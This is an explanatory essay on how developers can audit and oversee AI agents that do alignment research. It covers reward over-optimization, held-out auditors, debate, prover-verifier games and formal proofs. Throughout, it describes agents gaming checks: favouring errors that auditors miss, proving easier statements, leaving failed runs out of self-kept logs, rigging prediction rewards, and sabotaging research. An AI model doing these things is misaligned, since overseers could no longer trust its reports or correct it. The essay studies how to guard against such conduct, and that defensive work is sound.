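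Unaltered papers also contain mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them and considered 86 substantive, which is more than one per paper on average. In another test, the checker found only 60 per cent of planted mistakes, so it probably missed some real ones too. A developer who treats every rejection of an unaltered paper as a false alarm will therefore overestimate how often careful auditors raise false alarms. Replicated research is a better source of correct outputs.

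The developer can use mistakes that people made naturally as the wrong outputs. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes SPOT, a collection of errors from papers with published corrections or retractions. Litvak concedes that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones in real papers, or how common each kind is.

There is less evidence on people who audit AI research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 auditors up to 90 minutes per project. The auditors distinguished deliberately flawed research from sound research little better than chance.

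Test conditions should match real audits as closely as possible. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which audits were 53.7 per cent accurate when auditors had only the manuscript and 81.5 per cent when they also had records of the work. A test that supplies the records would overrate auditors who normally see only the paper. To compare auditors, the developer also needs to give them the same errors, as *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) does by giving every auditor the same corrupted paper and code.

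### What AI judges reward

Developers often use an AI judge to produce the proxy reward, and they can test the judge on the same material they use to test the auditors. The ability to judge ideas is harder to test than the ability to find planted errors, because there is no answer key for ideas.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the journal that published each idea as a proxy for the idea's quality. They turned 120 recent management articles into short research pitches, keeping the question and the theory but removing the methods, the results and all names. The pitches came from four tiers of journal prestige, 30 from each, and judges had to assign each pitch to a tier. The human judges were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who gave 384 ratings, and 174 junior researchers, who gave 2,530. In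 March 2026 the team gave the same task to 11 AI models.

| Judge | Pitches assigned to the right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| AI models, average of 11 | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 AI models | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
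| Models fine-tuned on publication records | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority votes leave out pitches on which the vote was tied.

The AI judges were lenient. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, although a quarter of the pitches belonged there, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of all pitches in a single tier. Gong and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences made the models agreeable. Such a judge gives an agent little extra reward for improving a weak idea. Standard GRPO would also enlarge any small differences between the scores, which may depend more on wording than on the idea.

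*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three AI judges with 25,139 ratings by scientists. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension, and the judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), AI reviewers rated AI-written research proposals about one point higher than human-written ones, while human reviewers scored the two groups about equally. Training an agent on such scores would reward it for writing like an AI system.

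The fine-tuned models reached 59 per cent accuracy at predicting a journal's prestige from a pitch that contained no methods or results, so that figure does not measure how well they judge correctness. If a developer used one as a reward model, the agent being trained would learn to propose the kind of question that leading journals publish.

The human judges were not a reliable standard either. The editors and board members scored 0.047 for agreement on the exact tier, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though they agreed more on which pitches were better. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate training in computer science or AI compared pairs of AI-written research reports, and two of them agreed on the better report only 58 per cent of the time. Expert audits used to measure correctness should therefore concentrate on questions experts can settle, for instance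 by rerunning an experiment on new data. Having two experts audit some of the same outputs would show how far their verdicts can be trusted.

### Asking the expert again during training

Testing auditors before training only measures how they judge outputs that training will replace. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) built repeated measurement into training. In one of their two tasks, a model read a proposal for an alignment research project and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to fit into about a week of work and be detailed enough to carry out without further decisions. The roughly 360 proposals came from two research fellowship programmes.

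Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the expert. Opus wrote a report on each plan's strengths and weaknesses, then scored the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 represented the work of a median alignment researcher. Haiku 4.5 also served as the proxy, grading plans with the expert's instructions at a much lower cost.

Ye and Benton first trained the model directly on the expert's scores, which raised the average score by 18 points but took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Training against the weak proxy recovered 39 per cent of that gain. During the proxy training, the expert's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred steps, much as they had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 39 per cent was measured just before the fall, and Ye and Benton needed the expert's scores to find that point.

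To get further, they used a loop:

1. Train against the proxy until the expert's scores fall.
2. Stop, and have the expert write fresh feedback on the model's current outputs.
3. Update the proxy with this feedback and resume training.

In the basic version, the expert graded 100 outputs every 50 steps, and training stopped when the average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the previous check. The feedback then went into new grading instructions for the proxy. In a second version, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's reports and scores. Fine-tuned proxies were harder to over-optimize, so the researchers updated them every 250 steps without waiting for the average score to fall.

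| Proxy for the planning task | Gap recovered | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proxy, never updated | 39% | Only for finding the stopping point |
| New grading instructions | About 35% | About 30 times fewer than direct training |
| Fine-tuning on expert feedback | 100% | 10 times fewer than direct training |

Giving the proxy new instructions did no better than leaving it alone, while fine-tuning it matched training on the expert directly. But even a tenth as many expert reports can still be a lot. Of the two fine-tuned versions, the one that used fewer expert reports started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If a human auditor spent four hours on each output, as they might on the deception paper, the first 3,000 would take 12,000 hours, more than six years of full-time work.

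The expert's written comments seem to have been more useful than the scores. Ye and Benton tested this on their other task, in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories. A proxy that learned only to predict the expert's scores failed much faster than one that also learned from the comments. Over-optimization of the scores-only proxy began within 200 steps of every update, even though it had as much data as the best fine-tuned version. In a smaller comparison, a proxy that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both. Auditors who only click "approve" or "reject" may therefore be leaving out much of what they know, but nobody ran the scores-only test on the planning task.

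### Tracking agreement between proxy and expert

Ye and Benton also looked for a warning that would come before the expert's scores fell. The algorithm compares outputs written for the same prompt, so the proxy and the expert need to agree on which of those outputs are better than the others. Let *A*(exp) be the amount by which the expert's score for an output exceeds the average for its prompt, and *A*(pr) the same for the proxy. These amounts are called advantages. For each prompt *x*, Ye and Benton calculate the correlation between them over the outputs *y*, then average over prompts:

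$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}\mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}}\mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}}\mid x]}\right]$$

The reasoning behind this measure is that a small training step makes each output more probable roughly in proportion to its advantage under the proxy. If *η* is the size of the step and *R*(exp) the expert's score, the expert's average score should therefore change by about

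$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\big]$$

When the two advantages tend to rise and fall together, this is positive, and training against the proxy should also please the expert.

That prediction was too optimistic in the experiments. The correlation fell during training, and faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimize, but the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton suggest that the approximation misses sudden collapses, such as when a model starts writing incoherent or overly long answers. The measure was more useful for choosing between proxies built in similar ways, since those with a higher correlation usually led to better results. A clean estimate required a lot of expert grading, around 1,000 outputs.

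They also tried to save effort by choosing which outputs the expert would give feedback on. They picked outputs on which the proxy's own grades varied most, or on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither method produced better grading instructions than picking at random.

These results come from one or two runs per method, and results varied noticeably between runs that differed only in their random starting point. More importantly, the experiment defines success as a high score from the expert model, and nobody carried out the plans to see whether the experiments would have worked. Ye and Benton reduced the gap between *R* and *A*, where *A* is the expert model's judgement, so a persuasive plan that Opus 4.5 overrated would count as progress. The expert model and the model in training came from the same developer and may miss the same errors. The loop shows how to keep a proxy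 close to an auditor's judgement as outputs change, which is useful only if the developer has a separate way to test that judgement.

### Keeping some checks out of the reward

A check is evidence of correctness only if correct outputs pass it more often than wrong ones. Suppose 30 per cent of an agent's outputs are wrong, and a check passes 90 per cent of the correct outputs and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 8.7 per cent of the outputs that pass are wrong. If the developer now rewards passing, training favours errors that the check misses. Suppose 80 per cent of wrong outputs eventually pass, while the agent makes as many errors as before. Then 27.6 per cent of passing outputs are wrong, which is so close to the 30 per cent among all outputs that a pass is almost worthless as evidence.

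This is why the developer needs held-out auditors, whose ratings never affect the reward. They should work differently from the regular auditors, for example by replicating experiments instead of reading papers. A second group of similar people might not be enough, because they may share the regular auditors' weaknesses. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the unused AI judges shared the weaknesses of the judges that were used.

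Held-out checks can also leak into training indirectly. If the developer compares 20 versions of the agent and keeps the one that the held-out auditors like best, the auditors' approval has become a selection criterion. Using their verdicts to update the reward model has a stronger effect. Ye and Benton did this deliberately. They added the expert judgements from each check to the material for the next proxy, which saved expert time but left no independent judge. A developer could instead decide in advance which expert audits will be used to improve the reward and which will only measure its effects.

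When held-out auditors discover a new kind of error, the developer should tell the regular auditors about it. The developer should then replace the check that revealed the error, because training will soon favour outputs that pass that check. Test papers also need replacing. Litvak accepts that publishing a set of planted errors destroys its value as a test, and notes that making another from ten new papers is straightforward.

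OpenAI applied a related principle to its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In September 2026 the company said that it hides this reasoning from the graders that score the model's outputs in training. If the graders had access to it, they would probably give higher scores to outputs with sensible-looking reasoning, and training would make the reasoning look more sensible whether or not it became more honest. The reasoning would then be less useful for finding out how the model reached its answer.

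A grader who can't see the reasoning might miss that the agent had doubts about its scoring script. The developer can recover some of that information by showing the reasoning to held-out auditors. Even if graders never see the reasoning, training on the outputs may change it somewhat, because the same network produces both.

### How many expert audits are enough

Suppose that 5 per cent of the work that auditors approved was wrong at an earlier point in training, and the developer wants to know if that share has risen to 10 per cent. The developer takes a random sample of recently approved outputs and sends them to an expert audit. With a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, the usual approximation for the sample size is

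$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}+0.842\sqrt{0.10\times0.90}}{0.10-0.05}\right)^2\approx 150$$

The number 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of detection.

The alarm threshold must be a whole number of wrong outputs. If 13 or more wrong outputs out of 150 trigger an alarm, an unchanged agent will trigger it 3.9 per cent of the time, and the test will detect a true rise in the error rate to 10 per cent about 75 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 12 raises the false alarm rate to 7.4 per cent and the detection rate to 83 per cent.

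The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions:

| Situation | Expert audits needed |
|---|---|
| Rise from 5% to 15% | About 45 |
| Rise from 5% to 10% | About 150 |
| Rise from 5% to 10%, but experts miss half of the wrong outputs | About 310 |
| Rise from 5% to 10%, with the earlier share also estimated from a sample | About 340 before and 340 after |
| Rise from 5% to 7% | About 820 |

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. With a threshold of 13, a developer who tests an unchanged agent ten times has about a one in three chance of at least one alarm. After the first alarm, the developer should therefore pause training and take another sample before deciding that something has gone wrong.

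It is better to compare an agent's current outputs with those of its best earlier version than with those of the untrained agent. In the three-kinds example, 25.2 per cent of approved outputs are wrong before training, 13.5 per cent at round 2 and 24.5 per cent at round 9. A developer who compared round 9 with the untrained agent would see no deterioration, although the share of approved outputs that were wrong had almost doubled since round 2. About 70 expert audits would be enough to detect that rise. Before making the comparison, the developer would need to audit a fresh sample from the best earlier version to make sure that its result wasn't luck.

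Checking samples of approved work reveals only the errors that auditors missed. The developer should also have experts check some rejected outputs. Otherwise, no one would notice auditors wrongly rejecting unusual methods until the agent had stopped using them.

### When to stop, refresh or roll back

A developer who sees a bad result still has to find out whether the outputs or the auditors have changed. Continuing to mix a few papers with known answers into the regular auditors' normal work helps with this. Using new papers of the same difficulty each time would keep auditors from recognizing them. If the auditors still do well on these papers but experts find more incorrect work among the outputs the auditors approve, the change is probably in the outputs.

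| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors rate current outputs lower than the reward model predicted | The reward model is out of date | Pause, collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model |
| Experts find more wrong work among approved outputs, but auditors do as well as before on known papers | Training has favoured errors that auditors miss | Stop, improve the auditing and test it on the new errors before collecting more ratings |
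| Auditors do worse on known papers | Auditors are tired, hurried or too trusting | Pause, correct the cause and discard the recent ratings |

Fresh ratings solve only the problem of an outdated reward model. The developer should also stop training if auditors approve any one kind of wrong output more often than correct work, even if that kind is still too rare to affect the average.

Better ratings may be enough to repair an agent if the decline is small. In round 10 of the three-kinds example, 24.5 per cent of outputs are persuasively wrong. If auditors then learned to approve only 40 per cent of such errors while still approving 80 per cent of correct work, the simple selection rule would reduce the errors to 3.9 per cent of outputs in three rounds.

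Ye and Benton's results with real models were less encouraging. They found over-optimization hard to reverse, so they checked for it often. In the story-writing task, they also went back to the original model and trained it again with the updated proxies. This recovered the full gap with the second and third proxies, which had learned from feedback on later stories as well as the untrained model's, but not with the first, which had learned only from feedback on the untrained model's stories. So if the problem persists after a refresh, the developer can return to a copy of the agent from before the decline and keep the improved reward model.

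To be able to roll back the agent, the developer has to save a copy of it at every check and record which copy produced each output. Rolling back the agent doesn't correct the papers that auditors approved in the meantime, so the developer has to audit those again, starting with any that other research or a deployment decision already relies on.

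## Giving auditors evidence they can check

Expert audits are slow partly because the auditor has to reconstruct what the agent did. A developer can speed them up by making the agent supply evidence along with its conclusions. Which evidence to ask for depends on what could settle the question.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work just by whether a number improved. In what he calls normal science, they compare hypotheses with data or check mathematics by established methods. For conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they have to rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making progress here. He is most hopeful about automating alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check,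 and would use that work to help automate the rest.

An auditor can therefore ask whether a formal proof, an experiment or only an argument could settle a claim. For the first two, the agent can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing its paper is:

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether a formal statement follows from its axioms | Whether that statement is the right one |
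| Rerunnable code and raw data | Whether the reported numbers come from the reported procedure | Whether the procedure measures the right thing |
| Prediction made before the result | Whether the agent can anticipate a new case | Cases whose outcome nobody will see in time |
| Independent replication | Whether the result depends on the first team's code and choices | Assumptions that both teams share |

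### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. An auditor who trusts Lean has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but doesn't have to follow the proof. They also have to make sure that the proof adds no axioms and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing step.

A recent case in physics shows how much reading this can save. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page written proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists accepted the result two weeks later, after checking that the Lean version corresponded to the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the written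 proof.

But a valid proof will pass the check even if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose an agent proves that a detector catches every scheming model, but its formal definition of a scheming model contradicts itself. No model can meet that definition, so the theorem is true but gives no evidence that the detector works.

Careful people also make mistakes when they write formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also notes that a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements has had 511 corrections of this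 kind.

If an agent's reward depended only on whether Lean accepted its proof, the agent could get more reward by proving an easier statement. The developer should therefore settle the formal statement before the agent starts work and prevent the agent from changing it.

Even when a formal proof has the right statement, it may not confirm the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean accepted the proof even though the written argument was false.

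Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean result requires five, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

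The mismatch matters to someone who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate, which Lean has never checked, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, though a person can still compare one lemma with its formal version. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, suggests making that comparison easier by giving each step in a detailed written proof its own named counterpart in the formal proof.

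### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* the release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

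*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results have a complete Lean proof. That leaves people to check the other families, about 216 of them, some of which OpenAI acknowledges could contain errors. An expert who needed a week for each would take more than four years, whereas producing them took about 650 hours of computing.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after their release, because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the mistakes, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos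 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) attributes the discovery behind the withdrawals to outside experts.

These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but that isn't an error rate, because few people had examined the others closely. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

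*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports more detailed checks of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. An AI refereeing tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision, so the model had mostly reached true results through partly wrong arguments.

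Repeated AI review can give false confidence. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, twelve rounds of checks by several leading models found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. If each round had independently had a 30 per cent chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only 1.4 per cent of the time. The rounds probably tended to miss the same kinds of error, or each had a much lower chance of catching this one. Case studies of a tool's successes can't show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

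A Lean proof doesn't make a result easy to understand either. One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. It has a Lean proof, but the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people appeared to have understood almost none of the 372 results. Three days later, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The five physicists did that check for Yang–Mills, which was released separately.

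An auditor also needs to know how many problems the model failed to solve. Suppose it solved 350 of 4,000 correctly, and 1 per cent of its 3,650 failures produced a wrong proof that passed the developer's checks. The developer would publish about 37 wrong proofs, nearly a tenth of all the proofs it published. The 1 per cent is invented, but the example shows how a low rate of missed errors can matter when most attempts fail. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that an advisory group OpenAI consulted has asked AI companies to disclose how they select problems and to fund experts who analyse the results.

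A developer can avoid some of this backlog by choosing problems whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI selects open problems for *FrontierMath* whose proposed solutions a program can verify, because judging written mathematics is laborious and error-prone even for people. This works well for problems that ask for a specific object, such as a counterexample, but it excludes a lot of mathematics.

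### Evidence from experiments

Most AI research is empirical, so the most useful evidence is usually code that runs from start to finish, the raw data and a log of every run. In the deception paper, the raw data are the model's answers to the 200 questions before and after training. With these, an auditor could label 50 of the later answers by hand, without using the scoring script. If 38 per cent were really deceptive, the auditor would expect to find about 19, whereas the paper's figure of 10 per cent implies five. The computing system should write the log, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave out the nineteen runs that failed.

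Rerunning the code wouldn't expose the phrase-counting script, since the same script would produce the same figure. A second team working only from the written method would have to devise its own way of recognising deception, and would probably get a different figure. The developer could use people or a differently trained model as the second team, since copies of the original agent might also choose to count phrases.

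A developer can also ask the agent to predict results that nobody knows yet, and reward it for accuracy instead of approval. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives to an outcome, and *o* be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A standard rule pays 1 − (*p* − *o*)². If the agent's real estimate is *θ*, its expected reward is

$$1-\theta(1-p)^2-(1-\theta)p^2$$

which is highest when *p* = *θ*. An agent that gives its method a 30 per cent chance of working on new questions would expect 0.79 for admitting this and 0.43 for claiming 90 per cent. Exaggeration doesn't pay, however persuasive the paper.

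An agent can exploit this rule by predicting things that are nearly certain if it chooses its own questions, or by influencing the outcome if it runs the experiment, so someone else should choose the questions and measure the results. If they measure deception by counting phrases, the agent will learn to predict phrase counts. Predictions about a far more capable model also can't earn a reward until that model exists.

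### Training a model to write checkable solutions

This evidence is of little use if the auditor can't follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to make its solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. The problems had known answers, and a much smaller model, the verifier, stood in for a person with limited ability.

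The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover then trains to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover trains to write wrong ones that it also accepts. If *V*(*y*) is the verifier's score for a solution *y*, and *C*(*y*) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, their rewards in simplified form are

$$r_{\text{helpful}}=C(y)\,V(y),\qquad r_{\text{sneaky}}=\big(1-C(y)\big)\,V(y)$$

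The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky prover's, and the cycle repeats. In effect, the sneaky prover searches for persuasive errors so that the verifier can learn to reject them, which the auditors in the three-kinds example never learned to do.

During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used no human ratings. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to check. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging heavily optimized solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

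The prover trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. A developer could try to avoid it by having one model find the answer and another rewrite it for the auditor, but the Navier–Stokes proof shows that two versions of an argument can diverge.

People also became worse at recognising the sneaky prover's wrong solutions. Unlike the verifier, they hadn't learned from examples of those errors, so a developer who uses this method should train auditors on the sneaky prover's outputs too. Those outputs would also make good test papers, since no one has to invent the errors.

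The main obstacle to using the method in research is that both rewards depend on *C*(*y*), which requires knowing whether a solution is correct. This is easy in school mathematics but impossible when the question is whether a safety method will work on a far more capable model. At best, a model would learn to write clearly on problems with known answers and keep doing so on others.

### Debate before a judge

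Debate is a training method meant to work without known correct answers. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks a winner, and the winner receives the reward. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

A debate can also make a long argument short enough to judge. Suppose one system presents an argument with 1,024 steps, and its opponent knows where the error is. The first system has to state what it has established by the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the error. They divide that half in the same way. After ten rounds, the judge only has to check the one remaining step.

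In a debate over the deception paper, the opponent could point to three answers that are plainly deceptive but contain none of the listed phrases. The judge could then see the fault in a few minutes, even without having thought to examine the script.

Debate has had encouraging results in experiments where the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one, while AI judges were right 76 and 48 per cent of the time. The judges could rely on verified quotations from the text, so they had evidence as well as rhetoric. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged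 disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to one AI adviser.

These questions have known answers, and a judge could have settled many of them by reading the text. Research may give the honest side a harder task. A dishonest system can build an argument so complicated that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step, and the halving method then fails. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a version in which one system divides the claim into smaller ones and the other assigns them probabilities. They prove that an honest system can then win without needing far more computation than its opponent, if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. Nobody knows how often research arguments meet that condition.

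### Using debate in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI researcher trustworthy. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlines an argument that an AI agent working inside an AI company won't cause serious harm by, for example, producing false results. The developer uses debate to train the agent to be honest, then continues with online training while the agent works. The argument makes four claims:

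1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The first claim assumes that the agent has tried enough strategies during training. If the agent never tries a strong honest argument, training can't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues therefore call for guarantees about exploration, which remain an open problem.

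The second claim is the most relevant to optimizing for approval. It assumes that an honest debater can usually win and that the judges' mistakes don't consistently favour the other side. If judges prefer a tidy falsehood to an awkward truth, the best debater will be the most persuasive agent. Debate then becomes another way of training on auditors' ratings, although the opponent has an incentive to point out the auditors' mistakes.

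Online training supports the third claim, because the agent keeps learning from debates about its current work. But those debates rely on the same judges, so training can't correct an error that the judges reliably miss. The fourth claim is Christiano's low-stakes condition, so the argument doesn't cover a safety assessment that decides whether a company releases a system.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case and mark its open problems. The sketch is useful to a developer because each claim could fail separately and needs its own evidence. For instance, an excellent debating record would support the first claim but not the second.

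### What debate still leaves to judgement

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a later paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and three of the sketch's four authors (Buhl, Pfau and Irving), raises two objections to debate and other forms of scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

First, dividing a hard question into smaller ones doesn't remove the need for judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a model that researchers deliberately gave a bad trait. Somebody must judge how relevant the experiment is to whether the next agent is scheming. That relevance can't be calculated, experts may disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly.

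The second objection is that judges may not be able to combine the answers from separate debates. In the original form of debate, a claim rests on a chain of deductions and is true if every step holds. A safety assessment rests on probabilities, which are usually correlated, as in the example of ten papers that share an assumption. Judges could be right in a separate debate about each paper and still not know how strongly the ten together support a conclusion.

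An opponent in a debate could point out the shared assumption, which seems to be an advantage over rating papers one at a time. But the judge would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how far this holds for alignment research. They also suggest choosing and training judges carefully, making agents point out their most important decisions, and using structured group deliberation, though they doubt that these steps will be enough. Carlsmith similarly finds it hard to imagine AI assistance enabling the average online worker to evaluate new research in string theory.

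One proposal for handling correlated evidence is to replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to convey the same information. The new studies would be scored on how well a separate agent, reading only them, could predict the conclusions of the old ones. Auditors would then have less to read and fewer dependencies to untangle. But a good score only shows that the new studies faithfully represent the old ones. If a hundred old studies share a false assumption, new studies with a perfect score would reproduce their mistaken conclusions.

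### Training on easier tasks

A developer could also avoid judging the hardest work directly by training an agent on related tasks that auditors can judge well, and relying on it to apply what it learns to the harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. The developer might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns what makes models behave honestly.

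The scoring rule above could supply the reward without relying on any auditor's opinion. But the agent would learn only what the tests measure. If the tests count phrases, the agent could become excellent at predicting their results without learning anything about honesty. The developer would then have no direct way to notice, because that would require judging the agent's experiments, which is the hard task the training was meant to avoid.

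Models already write well, even though good writing has no answer key. Some people therefore expect this problem to solve itself as developers train models on a wider range of tasks with checkable answers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so models could learn it from reliable human feedback. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong.

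Carlsmith is more optimistic. He argues that auditors can evaluate the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself, for example by experimenting on how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. He thinks such experiments could be extremely powerful if the models aren't deliberately distorting the evidence, even without much insight into the models' internal workings. The experiments are empirical work, where checking works best, so AI researchers could do a great deal of it. He also expects the problem to attract effort because companies need to solve it in many other fields, though that effort may come too late to help with alignment.

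Researchers can measure part of what is in dispute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Researchers could train an agent on easier questions, or give non-experts the help of a debate, and use the experts' verdicts to check whether either worked. They also suggest testing on recently completed research whose results the model can't have seen in training. Success on such tests might not carry over from questions that are hard for some people to questions that are hard for everyone, but failure would be a clear reason not to rely on the method.
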